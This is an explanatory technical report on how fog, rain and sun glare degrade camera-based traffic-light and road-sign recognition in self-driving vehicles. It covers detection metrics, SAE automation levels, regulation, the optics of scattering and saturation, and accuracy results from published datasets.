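# Reliability of self-driving vehicles' perception in glare and bad weather, and what must be shown before deployment

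## Traffic-light and sign recognition, and who is driving

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes by computer. It senses its surroundings with cameras, and often with radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). Driverless taxis have carried passengers in a few cities since 2020, and many ordinary cars now have systems that steer and brake while a person watches the road. Both must recognise traffic lights and signs, and they rely mainly on cameras to do so because lidar gives little help with the colour of a lamp. Only a few traffic lights also broadcast their state by radio so far.

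A recognition network is a neural network (a program that learns from labelled examples) that finds traffic lights or signs in an image and outputs what they show. It makes more mistakes when fog or rain reduces the image's contrast, or when glare (strong light that reaches the camera) saturates or washes out part of the image. The danger of these mistakes depends on how the rest of the vehicle responds to a wrong reading and whether a person is there to correct it.

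### One red light, from exposure to braking

*The ATLAS of Traffic Lights* (Polley, Polley and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete chain of this sort that ran on a research car in Karlsruhe, Germany. Suppose that car approaches a red light at 50 km/h.

Three forward cameras each take 20 images a second. If an exposure is too long, a glowing lamp appears white in the image, and if it is too short, the housing around the lamp is too dark to see. The telephoto camera has a 31-degree field of view, the medium camera 61 degrees and the wide camera 106 degrees. A traffic light is only two to four pixels wide in the medium camera's image at 130 metres and in the telephoto camera's image at about 200 metres. Close to the stop line, the light may be above the medium camera's view, so within 10 metres of the junction the software switches its second image stream from the telephoto camera to the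 wide one.

Each image goes to a YOLO-family detector, a network that finds and labels all the objects in an image in a single pass. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every traffic light it finds. It gives each box a confidence score and a class, which combines the signal state (e.g. red, yellow or green) with the pictogram, such as a left arrow.

A junction usually has several lights, and only some of them apply to the car's lane. The box around a detected light gives its direction but not its distance, so the software projects a ray from the camera through the centre of the box and measures how far the ray passes from each traffic light on a stored high-definition map. It then pairs boxes with mapped lights so that the total distance is smallest, and accepts a pairing only if the gap is under 2 metres. Minimising the total works better than matching each box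 to its nearest light when the car has misjudged its own position by a metre or two, because every ray shifts the same way and the nearest light may be the neighbouring lane's signal. The map also records which lights form a "signal group", meaning they govern the same movement, such as turning right.

For every mapped light, the software keeps the last nine detections. It weights each by its confidence, reduces that weight to zero over three seconds, and halves it if the arrow in the image does not match the arrow on the map. The software chooses the state with the largest total weight. The planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, then looks up the signal group for its route and brakes if the light is red or its state is unknown. If the light is yellow, the planner calculates whether the car can stop before the line, and continues if it cannot.

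Polley and colleagues measured a delay of 81 milliseconds from image to processed result, and another 103 milliseconds when a light changes, because three to five new detections have to outweigh the old ones. At 50 km/h the car travels about 2.6 metres in those 184 milliseconds, and a little over 5 metres in the longest delay they recorded, 381 milliseconds. A gentle stop at 1 m/s² takes 96 metres, so recognising a light from far away matters more here than processing it quickly. For lights visible from far off, the car first read them correctly at 169.5 metres on average.

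The safety driver never had to override the system in 230 minutes of automated driving. In the ten minutes that the researchers labelled by hand, the output within 120 metres of a light was right 99.33 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time it was late to register a change of light. Ten minutes in one city is too small a sample to show much about rare errors.

Self-driving vehicles read road signs with the same camera and the same sort of detector they use for traffic lights. Signs are easier in one respect, because a speed-limit sign normally shows the same limit all day and the software can check its reading against a map. For a traffic light, a map can store the position but not the current colour.

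### How researchers score a detector

To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with boxes that people have drawn, the "ground truth". The overlap between a detected box $D$ and a true box $G$ is the intersection over union:

$$IoU = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

If a traffic light is 10 pixels wide and 30 tall, and the detected box is the same size but 2 pixels too far to the right, the two share 240 pixels and together cover 360, so the IoU is 0.67. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, note that the image benchmark Pascal VOC requires 0.5 and the driving benchmark KITTI 0.7. This box would therefore count as correct under Pascal VOC but as an error under KITTI. Small lights are affected most. For a light 4 pixels wide, the same 2-pixel shift reduces the IoU to 0.33, which is below both thresholds.

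Once a threshold has sorted the boxes into true positives (TP), false positives (FP, a detection with no matching light) and false negatives (FN, a light the detector did not find), two ratios follow:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of detections that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of real lights that the detector found. Accepting less confident detections usually raises recall and lowers precision. The average precision (AP) of one class, say "red", is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP (mean average precision) is the mean of the APs over all $N$ classes:

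$$AP_c = \int_0^1 P_c(R)\,dR, \qquad mAP = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} AP_c$$

Many papers average the score over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, as Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *TigAug*, a study on testing traffic-light detectors. The best detector in the Karlsruhe project scored 0.72 at the 0.5 threshold but only 0.54 averaged over all ten.

Both figures look low beside the 99.33 per cent correct on the road, but they measure different things. The mAP covers every labelled light in every image, including those a few pixels wide, and requires the right arrow as well as the right colour. The road figure covers only the nearest signal that applied to the car, after the map and the nine-detection memory had filtered out stray errors. A middling mAP can therefore go with good driving, but a high mAP with poor driving is more worrying.

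### Equal scores, unequal danger

A hypothetical test compares three detectors on four red lights and four green ones. Detector A finds every light except one red one. Its precision for red stays at 1 up to a recall of 0.75, where the curve ends, so its AP for red is 0.75. Its AP for green is 1, so its mAP is 0.875.

Detector B finds that same red light but labels it green, with less confidence than it gives the four real greens. Its red AP is again 0.75. The false green doesn't lower green AP, because it ranks last among the green detections, after recall has already reached 1.

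Detector C finds all eight lights but also detects two red lights that do not exist. These false detections rank second and third in confidence among its six red detections. The usual method takes the highest precision at each recall or above. That gives a precision of 1 for the first quarter of the curve and 4/6 for the rest, which again averages 0.75.

| Detector | Error | AP red | AP green | mAP | Likely result on the road |
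|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Misses one red light | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | Stops if a map says a light is there; otherwise may drive through |
| B | Reads one red light as green | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | Drives into crossing traffic |
| C | Adds two red lights that do not exist | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 | Brakes for nothing; risk of a rear-end collision |

All three errors, or something close to them, have happened. Polley and colleagues report that an earlier system, described by Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues in *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019), sometimes mistook red for green. Lu and colleagues cite a Tesla on Autopilot that slowed down while travelling at highway speed because its software mistook the moon for a yellow light. Misses seem to be the most common of the three, at least in the trial that *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous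 Systems* (2021) discusses, where most errors were failures to detect a light and most occurred far from it.

That is fairly good news for a car with a map. The map shows where a light should be, so the car can treat a failure to detect it as red, as the Karlsruhe car did. But under this rule the car will also stop at a green light it fails to detect, and the rule gives no protection against detector B, which reports "green" with high confidence. A car without a map can't use the rule because it doesn't have the locations of the lights.

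A single score is therefore not enough. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) makes the general criticism that mAP and similar measures ignore how severe different misclassifications are. One remedy, from *Safety Case Templates*, is to make a separate claim about how often the system mistakes red for green, alongside the claim about overall performance. Possatti and colleagues had already reported the distance at which the car first identified the light correctly, as well as a confusion matrix, a table that counts the system's outputs for each true state of the light.

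Others have tried to build danger into the score. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, weight each object by how soon the car might hit it and how badly a collision would injure someone, so a pedestrian stepping into the road counts far more than a car behind that is driving away. This works for things a car can run into, but misreading a traffic light is dangerous because of the traffic the light holds back, which the time to collision with its post does not measure.

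### Who must respond when recognition fails

A misread traffic light has different consequences in different cars because different parties are responsible for catching the error. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, provides the common vocabulary and sorts driving automation into six levels.

| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who must respond to a failure |
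|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | Person | Person |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Person | Person, at once |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Person | Person, at once |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | System | Person, when the system asks |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | System | System |

SAE uses "driver assistance" only for Level 1, where the system either steers or controls speed. In everyday use the term also covers Level 2, where the system does both but a human must watch the road and remains the driver. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name. From Level 3 upwards, SAE uses the term "automated driving system" for a system that does the whole driving task within stated limits. The levels describe roles and don't measure skill, so a driver who stops paying attention at Level 2 is still the driver.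 A car can run at Level 4 on one road and Level 2 on the next, depending on which feature is engaged.

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), ISO's technically equivalent text, does not count a momentary lapse in a Level 1 or 2 feature as a "system failure" if it results from the limits of the feature's design. If low sun hides a red light from a Level 2 car for two seconds, that is not a system failure, because the driver is expected to handle such lapses. A Level 3 system must recognise when it can no longer cope, ask the person to take over, and keep driving for at least several seconds after asking. A Level 4 system must cope without human help, because there may be nobody in the car, or only a passenger asleep in the back.

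A Level 4 system must then reach a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not go on. In one of the ISO examples, a driverless car in a city centre develops a fault, switches on its hazard lights, parks on the shoulder and calls for help. A draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, also lists stopping in the lane as a possible end state, though in fog that might be a poor place to stop. According to Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), the term is ambiguous and can mean either the safest state this particular system can reach or the state one should expect of any system, given the vehicle and the road. Under the second, stricter reading, a Level 4 car that can only stop in a live lane beside an empty shoulder has not reached a minimal risk condition.

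A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which its makers designed it to drive. A maker can exclude dense fog, but the car must then recognise dense fog when it meets it. Low sun is harder to exclude because it can appear at any bend in the road. In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists heavy rain and low sunlight glaring into cameras among the critical scenarios for assessing a system. It also counts missed and false detections as safety hazards even when no component is broken.

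### Accuracy, safety, permission

Three questions need separate answers: how accurately the network recognises lights and signs, whether the vehicle as a whole is safe, and whether the law lets it drive without a person at the controls.

Regulators mostly address the safety of the whole vehicle. A United Nations body adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, and they take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The rules require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Mean average precision (mAP), a measure of detection accuracy, cannot establish that a system meets this standard. Approval of a driving system is also separate from permission to use it on the road. The European regulation sets the terms for approving a vehicle's driving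 system but leaves member states the right to regulate how such vehicles circulate in traffic.

Suppose a car's network reads every traffic light correctly, even in low sun and heavy rain, but its planner is set for a dry road and braking at 5 m/s², which would stop the car from 50 km/h in about 19 metres. A light turns yellow 30 metres ahead. The network detects the change, the planner calculates that there is room to stop, and the car brakes. Because wet leaves have halved the grip, the car needs 39 metres to stop and crosses the line at about 24 km/h. The car is unsafe even though it recognised the light correctly. The maker can correct the planner, and the car may then drive more safely than most people do, but it still cannot legally carry a passenger without a driver in a country that requires a person at the wheel.

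## How fog, rain and glare change the camera image

Light from a lamp or reflected off a sign passes through the air, the windscreen and the lens before it reaches the camera's sensor. *A review of the impact of rain on camera-based perception* (2023) traces the effects of rain along this path, and the other conditions can usefully be sorted the same way. Fog acts in the air, rain acts both in the air and on the glass, and glare arises in the lens and the sensor. Each damages the image differently, and software can repair only some of the damage.

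### Fog mixes every colour with grey

Fog consists of small water droplets. They deflect part of the light travelling from a sign to the camera, and they also deflect daylight from elsewhere into the camera. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, call the surviving light "direct transmission" and the added light "airlight". The standard scattering model adds the two:

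$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

Here $I$ is the brightness the camera records at a pixel, $J$ is the brightness it would record in clear air, and $A$ is the brightness of fog too deep to see through. The transmission $t$ is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera directly, $d$ is the distance to the object in metres, and $\beta$ is the scattering coefficient per metre, which is larger in thicker fog. The formula applies separately to the red, green and blue channels.

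Visibility is the distance at which fog cuts the contrast of a dark object to 5 per cent. Setting $t = 0.05$ gives

$$V = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\beta} \approx \frac{3}{\beta}$$

Mist officially becomes fog when visibility drops below 1 kilometre, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.003, according to *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026). Fog that matters to a car in town is much thicker. *FogDrive*, a set of simulated driving scenes (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), uses $\beta$ values of 0.018, 0.03 and 0.06 for visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres.

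Suppose visibility is 100 metres, so $\beta$ is 0.03. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, a speed-limit sign's white face is at 200, its black digits are at 30, and the fog is at 180.

| Distance | Direct light that survives | White face | Black digits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 100% | 200 | 30 | 170 |
| 20 m | 55% | 191 | 98 | 93 |
| 40 m | 30% | 186 | 135 | 51 |
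| 60 m | 17% | 183 | 155 | 28 |
| 90 m | 7% | 181 | 170 | 11 |

In fog, the white face of a distant speed-limit sign hardly changes, while its black digits turn a grey that almost matches it. The red border also fades, because airlight (light that the fog scatters toward the camera) raises its green and blue values as well as its red. A recognition network will therefore tend to miss distant signs, or find a sign and misread the number.

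Ding and colleagues restrict the model to daytime fog, mist and haze. They note that real fog is often patchy, so they assume an even density only around the car. The formula also describes light, but most cameras store brightness on a nonlinear scale (gamma correction), so figures like those in the table are approximate.

### Lamps grow halos, signs fade

Signal colours remain visible in fog much better than signs do, because a traffic light produces its own light and can be far brighter than the fog around it. If a lamp is ten times as bright as the fog, the model gives $10A \times 0.067 + 0.933A$, or about $1.6A$, at 90 metres, so the lamp still stands out clearly. A white sign 10 per cent brighter than the fog would appear less than 1 per cent brighter at that distance.

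The shape of the lamp doesn't survive as well. The simple model assumes that each ray is scattered only once, but in thick fog light bounces from droplet to droplet and reaches the camera from many directions, which produces a halo. Narasimhan and Nayar (2003), in *Shedding Light on the Weather*, treat the image of a lamp as its true shape blurred by a glow, and the width of the glow depends on the optical thickness $T = \beta d$. At a thickness of 1 or less the glow is too faint to see, and at 4 it is wide. In fog with a $\beta$ of 0.03, those values correspond to 33 and 133 metres. (Narasimhan and Nayar define visibility by a 2 per cent threshold, which would put the visibility of this same fog at 130 metres instead of 100.)

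In Narasimhan and Nayar's simulations of a coil-shaped lamp, the shape was roughly recognisable in rain but hard to make out in fog of the same optical thickness. A left arrow and a full disc on a traffic light can therefore both look like a round coloured blob. The network may then identify the colour correctly but misread the arrow, or merge two neighbouring lamps. Siogkas, Skodras and Dermatas, in *Traffic Lights Detection in Adverse Conditions Using Color, Symmetry and Spatiotemporal Information*, call this spreading of red and green the "blooming effect" and correct for it before they search for lamps. The distances above are only a rough guide, because Narasimhan and Nayar's model assumes a lamp that shines equally in all directions, which a traffic light does not.

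Signs are even harder to see through fog at night, because light from the car's headlights must pass through the fog to the sign and back. When visibility is 100 metres and the sign is 40 metres away, the fog lets through 30 per cent of the light one way but only 9 per cent over the round trip. The headlights also light up the fog in front of the camera, which adds a bright veil over the image.

Cassanelli, Cattini and Rovati (2026), in *On the effectiveness of the Meteorological Optical Range for representing visibility*, measured this veil in a fog chamber. They photographed a black-and-white target from 1 metre away while moving a lamp around it in steps of 5 degrees. The veil was strongest when the lamp shone along the camera's line of sight, as headlights nearly do. As the fog thinned, contrast recovered soonest with the lamp 30 to 65 degrees to the side, an angle more typical of a street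 lamp. Two roads with the same official visibility can therefore produce quite different camera images. The effect on a real road sign may be smaller, because the target was matt paint and signs reflect much more of a headlight's beam back towards the car.

### Rain in the air, on the glass and on the road

A falling raindrop crosses the image as a thin streak. Drops are small, fast and far apart, so their visibility depends heavily on the camera's settings, according to a Columbia University project. The project's measurements, at exposures from 8 to 125 milliseconds, confirmed that visibility is inversely proportional to the square root of exposure time, so going from 8 to 32 milliseconds halves it. But a car at 50 km/h moves 44 centimetres in 32 milliseconds, which can blur nearby objects, and the longer exposure lets in four times as much light, which can turn a lamp white in the image.

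Streaks are probably the least serious of the three problems for detecting traffic lights. They fall in a different place in every image, so a system that stores its last nine detections, like the Karlsruhe car's, can use the majority to override a bad one.

A drop that stays on the windscreen acts as a small extra lens, bending light before it reaches the camera. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, placed single drops of increasing size between a camera and a pedestrian. Sharpness fell steeply at a diameter of about 2 millimetres, and above about 3 millimetres the network's confidence dropped below the 80 per cent they required for a detection. The camera's lens opening was only about 2.3 millimetres wide (a 5 mm focal length divided by an f-number of 2.2), so a 3-millimetre drop could cover the whole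 beam of light from one part of the scene. A telephoto lens with a wider opening might be less affected by drops of this size. The researchers work for makers of thermal cameras and car glass, who have an interest in showing that ordinary cameras perform poorly, but the optics are simple enough to make the result believable.

At 20 images a second, a raindrop that covers a traffic light in the camera's view for one second spoils 20 images in a row, more than the nine-detection memory can cover. The light may be only a few pixels wide, so one drop can blur all of it. *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a review with its own tests, suggests that rain can degrade the image of such small objects beyond what software can repair. The usual error is again a missed light, but rain can cause it close to the junction, where fog would do little harm.

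Wet roads cause false detections. A smooth film of water reflects a red lamp as a long red smear below the real one, and a network may count both. *ProvRain* (2025) describes a system for detecting other vehicles at night. Its candidate lights include reflections, so a second network classifies each candidate as a headlight, taillight or artefact. Reflections of traffic lights are easier to identify if the car has a map. The mirror image of a lamp 5 metres above the road appears 5 metres below the road surface, far outside the 2 metres that the Karlsruhe software allows between a detection and a mapped light.

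### Glare: saturation, haze and flare

Strong light can damage an image in three ways, and a low sun often causes all of them at once.

A pixel in the camera sensor saturates when it has collected all the light it can hold, and it then outputs the maximum value however much more arrives. If the red, green and blue channels all reach 255, the pixel is white and carries no colour information. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists missed objects as the typical result of saturation.

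Veiling haze arises in the lens, where glass surfaces, dust and scratches scatter a little of the sun's light across the picture, including parts far from the sun. Like airlight in fog, the haze adds brightness and lowers contrast, but it doesn't depend on an object's distance. *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a common model, the "glare spread function", in which each bright point keeps its sharp peak and gains a faint, broad glow around it. This glow is negligible for an ordinary lamp, but the sun's can be brighter than a traffic light.

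Lens flare is the pattern of streaks, spots and haze that this stray light makes. *ISETHDR* (2024), a study of camera designs for driving, attributes its form to the shape of the lens opening, scratches and dust, and reflections between the glass elements. Flare creates contrast that does not exist in the scene. *Robust Glare Detection* (Esfahani and Wang, 2021) shows circular artefacts and firm edges in images with flare, and adds that glare varies between cameras because it depends on shutter speed and exposure. Flare can hide a lamp, and a round coloured spot might also be mistaken for one.

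### Why a low sun behind the signal is the hard case

The dynamic range of a scene is the ratio between its brightest and darkest parts, and a sensor's dynamic range is the largest such ratio it can record in one image. Engineers express both in decibels (dB), as 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. *ISETHDR* reports that in night driving, headlamps and street lamps can be 100,000 times as bright as dark areas nearby, a ratio of 100 dB. A sensor that stores brightness in 4,096 equal steps covers at most 72 dB.

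Exposure only shifts this window, so a single image may keep the lamp's colour or the shaded housing but not both.

When the sun is behind a traffic signal, several problems affect the same few pixels. The side of the housing that faces the car is in shadow, and the sky around it is at its brightest. The sun's disc is about half a degree wide, three times the width of a 30-centimetre signal 100 metres away, so the saturated area can cover the lamp entirely. Even if the disc is just beside the signal, the haze is thickest there. Shortening the camera's exposure to compensate for the sun also darkens the lamp.

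The closest published failure case comes from *LightFormer* (2023), which describes a network that decides from camera images whether a car may proceed. In one image with bright surroundings and a distant signal, the network output "pass" for going straight and for turning left, when the correct answer for both was "stop". *LightFormer* attributes the error to interference from ambient light. This is a single image, and the sun isn't necessarily behind the signal, but it shows that strong light can cause a network to misread a signal dangerously as well as miss it.

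### One red lamp in fog and in glare

Software can partly undo fog by reversing the scattering formula, $J = (I - A(1-t))/t$, but it can't do this for saturation. The table shows the difference for a hypothetical red lamp and green lamp, both 40 metres away. Each cell gives the red, green and blue values, ignoring halos. The fog is the same as before, weak haze adds 30 to every channel, and strong glare adds 240.

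| Condition | Red lamp | Green lamp | Red lamp after correction | Green lamp after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 220, 40, 30 | 30, 210, 150 | – | – |
| Fog | 192, 138, 135 | 135, 189, 171 | about 220, 40, 30 | about 30, 210, 150 |
| Weak haze | 250, 70, 60 | 60, 240, 180 | 220, 40, 30 | 30, 210, 150 |
| Strong glare | 255, 255, 255 | 255, 255, 255 | 15, 15, 15 | 15, 15, 15 |

In strong glare, the red lamp should have read 460, 280, 270 in the red, green and blue channels, and the green lamp 270, 450, 390. The sensor stops at 255, so it records both lamps as 255, 255, 255, and subtracting the glare makes both look switched off. No later processing can recover the colour from those pixels, so any colour a network outputs is a guess based on the surroundings, such as the lamp's position in the housing.

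Software can only partly remove fog from an image, because dividing by $t$ magnifies noise as well as contrast. An error of three brightness levels grows to 10 at 40 metres and to 45 at 90 metres. The software also needs good estimates of $A$, $\beta$ and the distance. Ding and colleagues obtain these estimates by tracking the same landmarks over several images as the car approaches them.

A clearer-looking image doesn't necessarily help a network either. Panwar and colleagues found that detectors trained directly on foggy images did better than those given cleared ones, and that standard measures of image quality poorly predicted which clearing method would help. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) used software to degrade a driving model's camera images, then tried six standard clean-up methods, but the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. In the 2020 review, software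 designed to remove rain made detection worse on real rainy images. The lost contrast may be recoverable in principle, but it seems better to train the network to work with low-contrast images.

### What better optics can restore

Saturation has to be prevented before or during the exposure. A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera does this by combining images taken at different exposures. The short exposure keeps detail in the lamp, and the long one keeps detail in the shadows. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a type that merges three successive images, which blurs anything that moves between them. In video, taking even two exposures per image halves either the frame rate or the resolution. Halving the frame rate would roughly double the time a system needs to collect enough new detections after a light changes. Newer single-shot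 designs, two of which *ISETHDR* simulates, avoid the wait between exposures.

In a test in *SoK* (2024), a review of camera security, a network detected a stop sign with HDR on but missed it with HDR off. The sign was 10 metres from the camera, and a rangefinder's laser was aimed at the lens from just below it. This is an easier case than a distant traffic light in sun glare, because a nearby sign fills many more pixels and the laser produces milder glare than the sun.

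HDR also can't remove haze or flare, because their light has already mixed with the light from the scene when it reaches the sensor. Even with a perfect sensor, the number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of the average. If haze contributes 10,000 photons to a pixel, the count varies by about 100, so a lamp that adds only 50 can't be distinguished from the noise, even though no pixel is saturated.

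Anti-reflective coatings reduce the reflections inside the lens that cause haze and flare, and a lens hood blocks sunlight from outside the field of view. Neither prevents saturation when the sun is in the picture, and a hood deep enough to block the sun would also block a traffic signal beside it.

An array of tiny mirrors in front of the sensor could dim only the brightest parts of a scene. *A DMD-Based Adaptive Modulation Method for High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) reports a dynamic range above 120 dB with such an array, meaning the brightest measurable light is more than a million times as intense as the darkest. The researchers built it to measure how materials deform in a laboratory, and they still have to make it smaller and fast enough for real-time use.

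Wipers briefly clear rain from the glass, which is one reason carmakers put the front camera behind the part of the windscreen that the wipers sweep. Drops collect again between strokes, and the wipers change the drops' size and shape. Cameras elsewhere on the car often have no wiper. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, judge water-repellent coatings inadequate for continuous driving and say that sprays need frequent renewal.

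Their alternative costs less than 100 euros and blows a curtain of air across the lens. With a dry lens, a small neural network detected a pedestrian in every image. In rain, it detected the pedestrian in 8.3 per cent of images without the air curtain and 41.6 per cent with it. The recordings lasted only 100 seconds per condition, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but even with the air curtain the network missed the pedestrian in most of the rain images.

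## Recognition accuracy on real images of glare and bad weather

Ideally, researchers would measure how much bad weather reduces accuracy by driving the same road with the same camera in clear and bad weather, then running the same network on both sets of images. Hardly any published studies do this. Most train a network on one collection of clear images and test it on another of bad-weather images, so the measured loss also includes the effects of different cameras, streets and labels.

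### Road signs in sun glare

Gray, Moraes and colleagues (2022), in *GLARE*, started with about 40 hours of dashcam video from around Orlando, Florida. They kept only the stretches that showed sun glare and a road sign together, a total of 18 minutes from 33 videos. They labelled every fifth frame, with a limit of 30 images per sign in each stretch, which produced 2,157 images of 41 sign types. The sun is visible in some images, while in others bright clouds or the camera's settings wash out the picture.

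They then trained seven detectors in three ways: on LISA (an older American sign dataset without strong glare), on GLARE, and on both together. They held out about a quarter of the GLARE images for testing. The table gives mAP averaged over the ten IoU thresholds.

| Detector | Trained on LISA | Trained on GLARE | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 0.100 | 0.346 | 0.411 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.150 | 0.410 | 0.439 |
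| Faster R-CNN (Swin version) | 0.206 | 0.452 | 0.487 |
| TOOD | 0.312 | 0.426 | 0.498 |
| Reported average of all seven | 0.194 | 0.396 | 0.423 |

The average therefore rose from 19.4 per cent to 42.3 per cent once the training included glare. (The seven individual scores for combined training actually average 45.3 per cent, so the published 42.3 is probably an arithmetic slip.)

Among the detectors trained without glare, the YOLO networks, which are popular because they run fast enough for a vehicle, scored lowest. TOOD, another single-pass detector, scored three times as high as YOLOX, and Gray and colleagues do not determine why. TOOD's pre-training on everyday photographs may not be the reason, because the same pre-training lowered the LISA-trained YOLOv8's score from 0.150 to 0.126.

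### Unfamiliar images or lost information?

The networks trained on LISA and on GLARE were tested on nearly the same images, except that the LISA-trained ones were not tested on sign types that LISA lacks. If one network can recognize a sign in an image, the image must still contain enough information to identify it, so much of the original loss in accuracy came from training and not from the optics.

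However, the Orlando cameras and roads were unfamiliar to the LISA-trained networks, as was the glare. The GLARE training images came from those cameras and roads, and sometimes showed the same physical sign as the test images. About half the sign types appear in only one video, so their training and test images can come from a single drive.

A drop this large can happen without a change in weather. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, trained a sign detector on a public European dataset and tested it on their own worldwide one, which uses identical sensors. It scored 0.38, while the same design trained on the worldwide data scored 0.65. Gray and colleagues would have needed glare-free images from their own cameras to isolate the effect of glare, but they report none.

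Even after training on glare, the best network scored only about 0.5, but glare may not account for all of the remaining gap. Some signs in the dataset are as small as 6 by 14 pixels and would be difficult in any light. Saturated pixels permanently lose their colour, so some of the loss must be permanent, but the GLARE dataset can't be used to measure how much.

### Traffic lights in rain and fog

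Polley and colleagues built the ATLAS dataset partly because their detector degraded severely in rain, though they don't report by how much. The existing datasets they examined had either no images of rain or a few of very light rain. ATLAS has 33,044 images with 72,998 labelled traffic lights, and 2,776 of the images (about 8 per cent) show medium to heavy rain.

A detector trained on DTLD, an earlier German dataset without rain, scored 0.53 on ATLAS at the 0.5 threshold. Adding the ATLAS training images raised this to 0.72 and left the score on DTLD's own test images about the same. Rain accounts for only part of the gain, because ATLAS also added a wide-angle camera, arrows that DTLD lacked, and scenes the researchers chose because earlier models had got them wrong.

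Polley and colleagues do not report separate scores for rain, darkness or low sun. If rain is as common in the test images as in the whole dataset, a detector could miss every light in the rain and still find about nine in ten lights overall.

Gurbindo, Brando and colleagues (2025), in *Object detection in adverse weather conditions for autonomous vehicles using Instruct Pix2Pix*, do give separate figures for traffic lights. They trained Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies them, on clear daytime images from the driving dataset BDD100K. They tested it on 250 more clear images from BDD100K and on 250 images each of real fog, rain, snow and night from another dataset, ACDC. These are the average precisions at the 0.5 threshold:

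| Condition | Vehicles | Signs | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.798 | 0.596 | 0.595 |
| Fog | 0.737 | 0.270 | 0.232 |
| Rain | 0.704 | 0.203 | 0.185 |
| Snow | 0.682 | 0.218 | 0.179 |
| Night | 0.522 | 0.266 | 0.176 |

In fog, the detector lost 8 per cent of its score for vehicles but 61 per cent for traffic lights. An mAP averaged over all object types would hide most of this difference.

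These losses are probably overstated, though. The clear and bad-weather images come from different datasets, and ACDC has no boxes for traffic lights or signs, so Gurbindo and colleagues drew one around each connected patch of pixels that ACDC marks as a light or sign. Two lights that touch in the image may therefore share one box, and a network that correctly finds them separately would lose points. This problem does not affect the vehicle scores.

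The same researchers also used a simulator to render 254 scenes in clear weather, fog and rain, keeping everything except the weather fixed. Faster R-CNN, trained only on clear scenes, scored 0.933 for traffic lights in clear weather, 0.769 in fog and 0.727 in rain. Its score for signs dropped more in fog, from 0.889 to 0.606, as expected from the optics.

When the training also included artificial bad weather, the score for lights was 0.852 in fog and 0.706 in rain, compared with a new clear-weather score of 0.874. This suggests that training can make up for most of the loss in fog but much less of the loss in rain. The result is weak evidence about real roads because the fog was simulated. The training rain also came from an image-editing network and may not have looked much like the simulator's rain.

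On the real images, similar training barely helped with traffic lights in fog or rain. The score rose from 0.232 to 0.258 in fog and stayed at about 0.18 in rain. The largest gain was in clear weather, where the score rose from 0.595 to 0.699.

### Adapting detectors without real bad-weather labels

Labelled images of traffic lights in bad weather are scarce, so some researchers alter clear images, whose labels they already have. Gakhar, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *TLDR*, used a method called Fourier domain adaptation. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail, and gives each pattern an amplitude $A$ (its strength) and a phase $P$ (its position). The method combines a clear image $x_c$ with a rainy or foggy one $x_w$:

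$$x_{new} = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(M\,A(x_w) + (1-M)\,A(x_c),\; P(x_c)\big)$$

The mask $M$ is 1 for the broadest patterns and 0 for the rest, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into an image. The new image has the overall tone of the bad weather but keeps the layout of the clear scene, so the boxes drawn on that scene still fit. This should suit fog, which greys the whole picture, better than drops on the glass.

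YOLOv8's mAP at the 0.5 threshold rose from 0.873 to 0.956. But the rain and fog in the test images were artificial, made by the same software that made the rainy and foggy training images. Gakhar and colleagues also split their images at random, and many were frames from the same videos, so a test image could be nearly identical to a training image. The experiment shows that a network can adapt to one kind of artificial weather.

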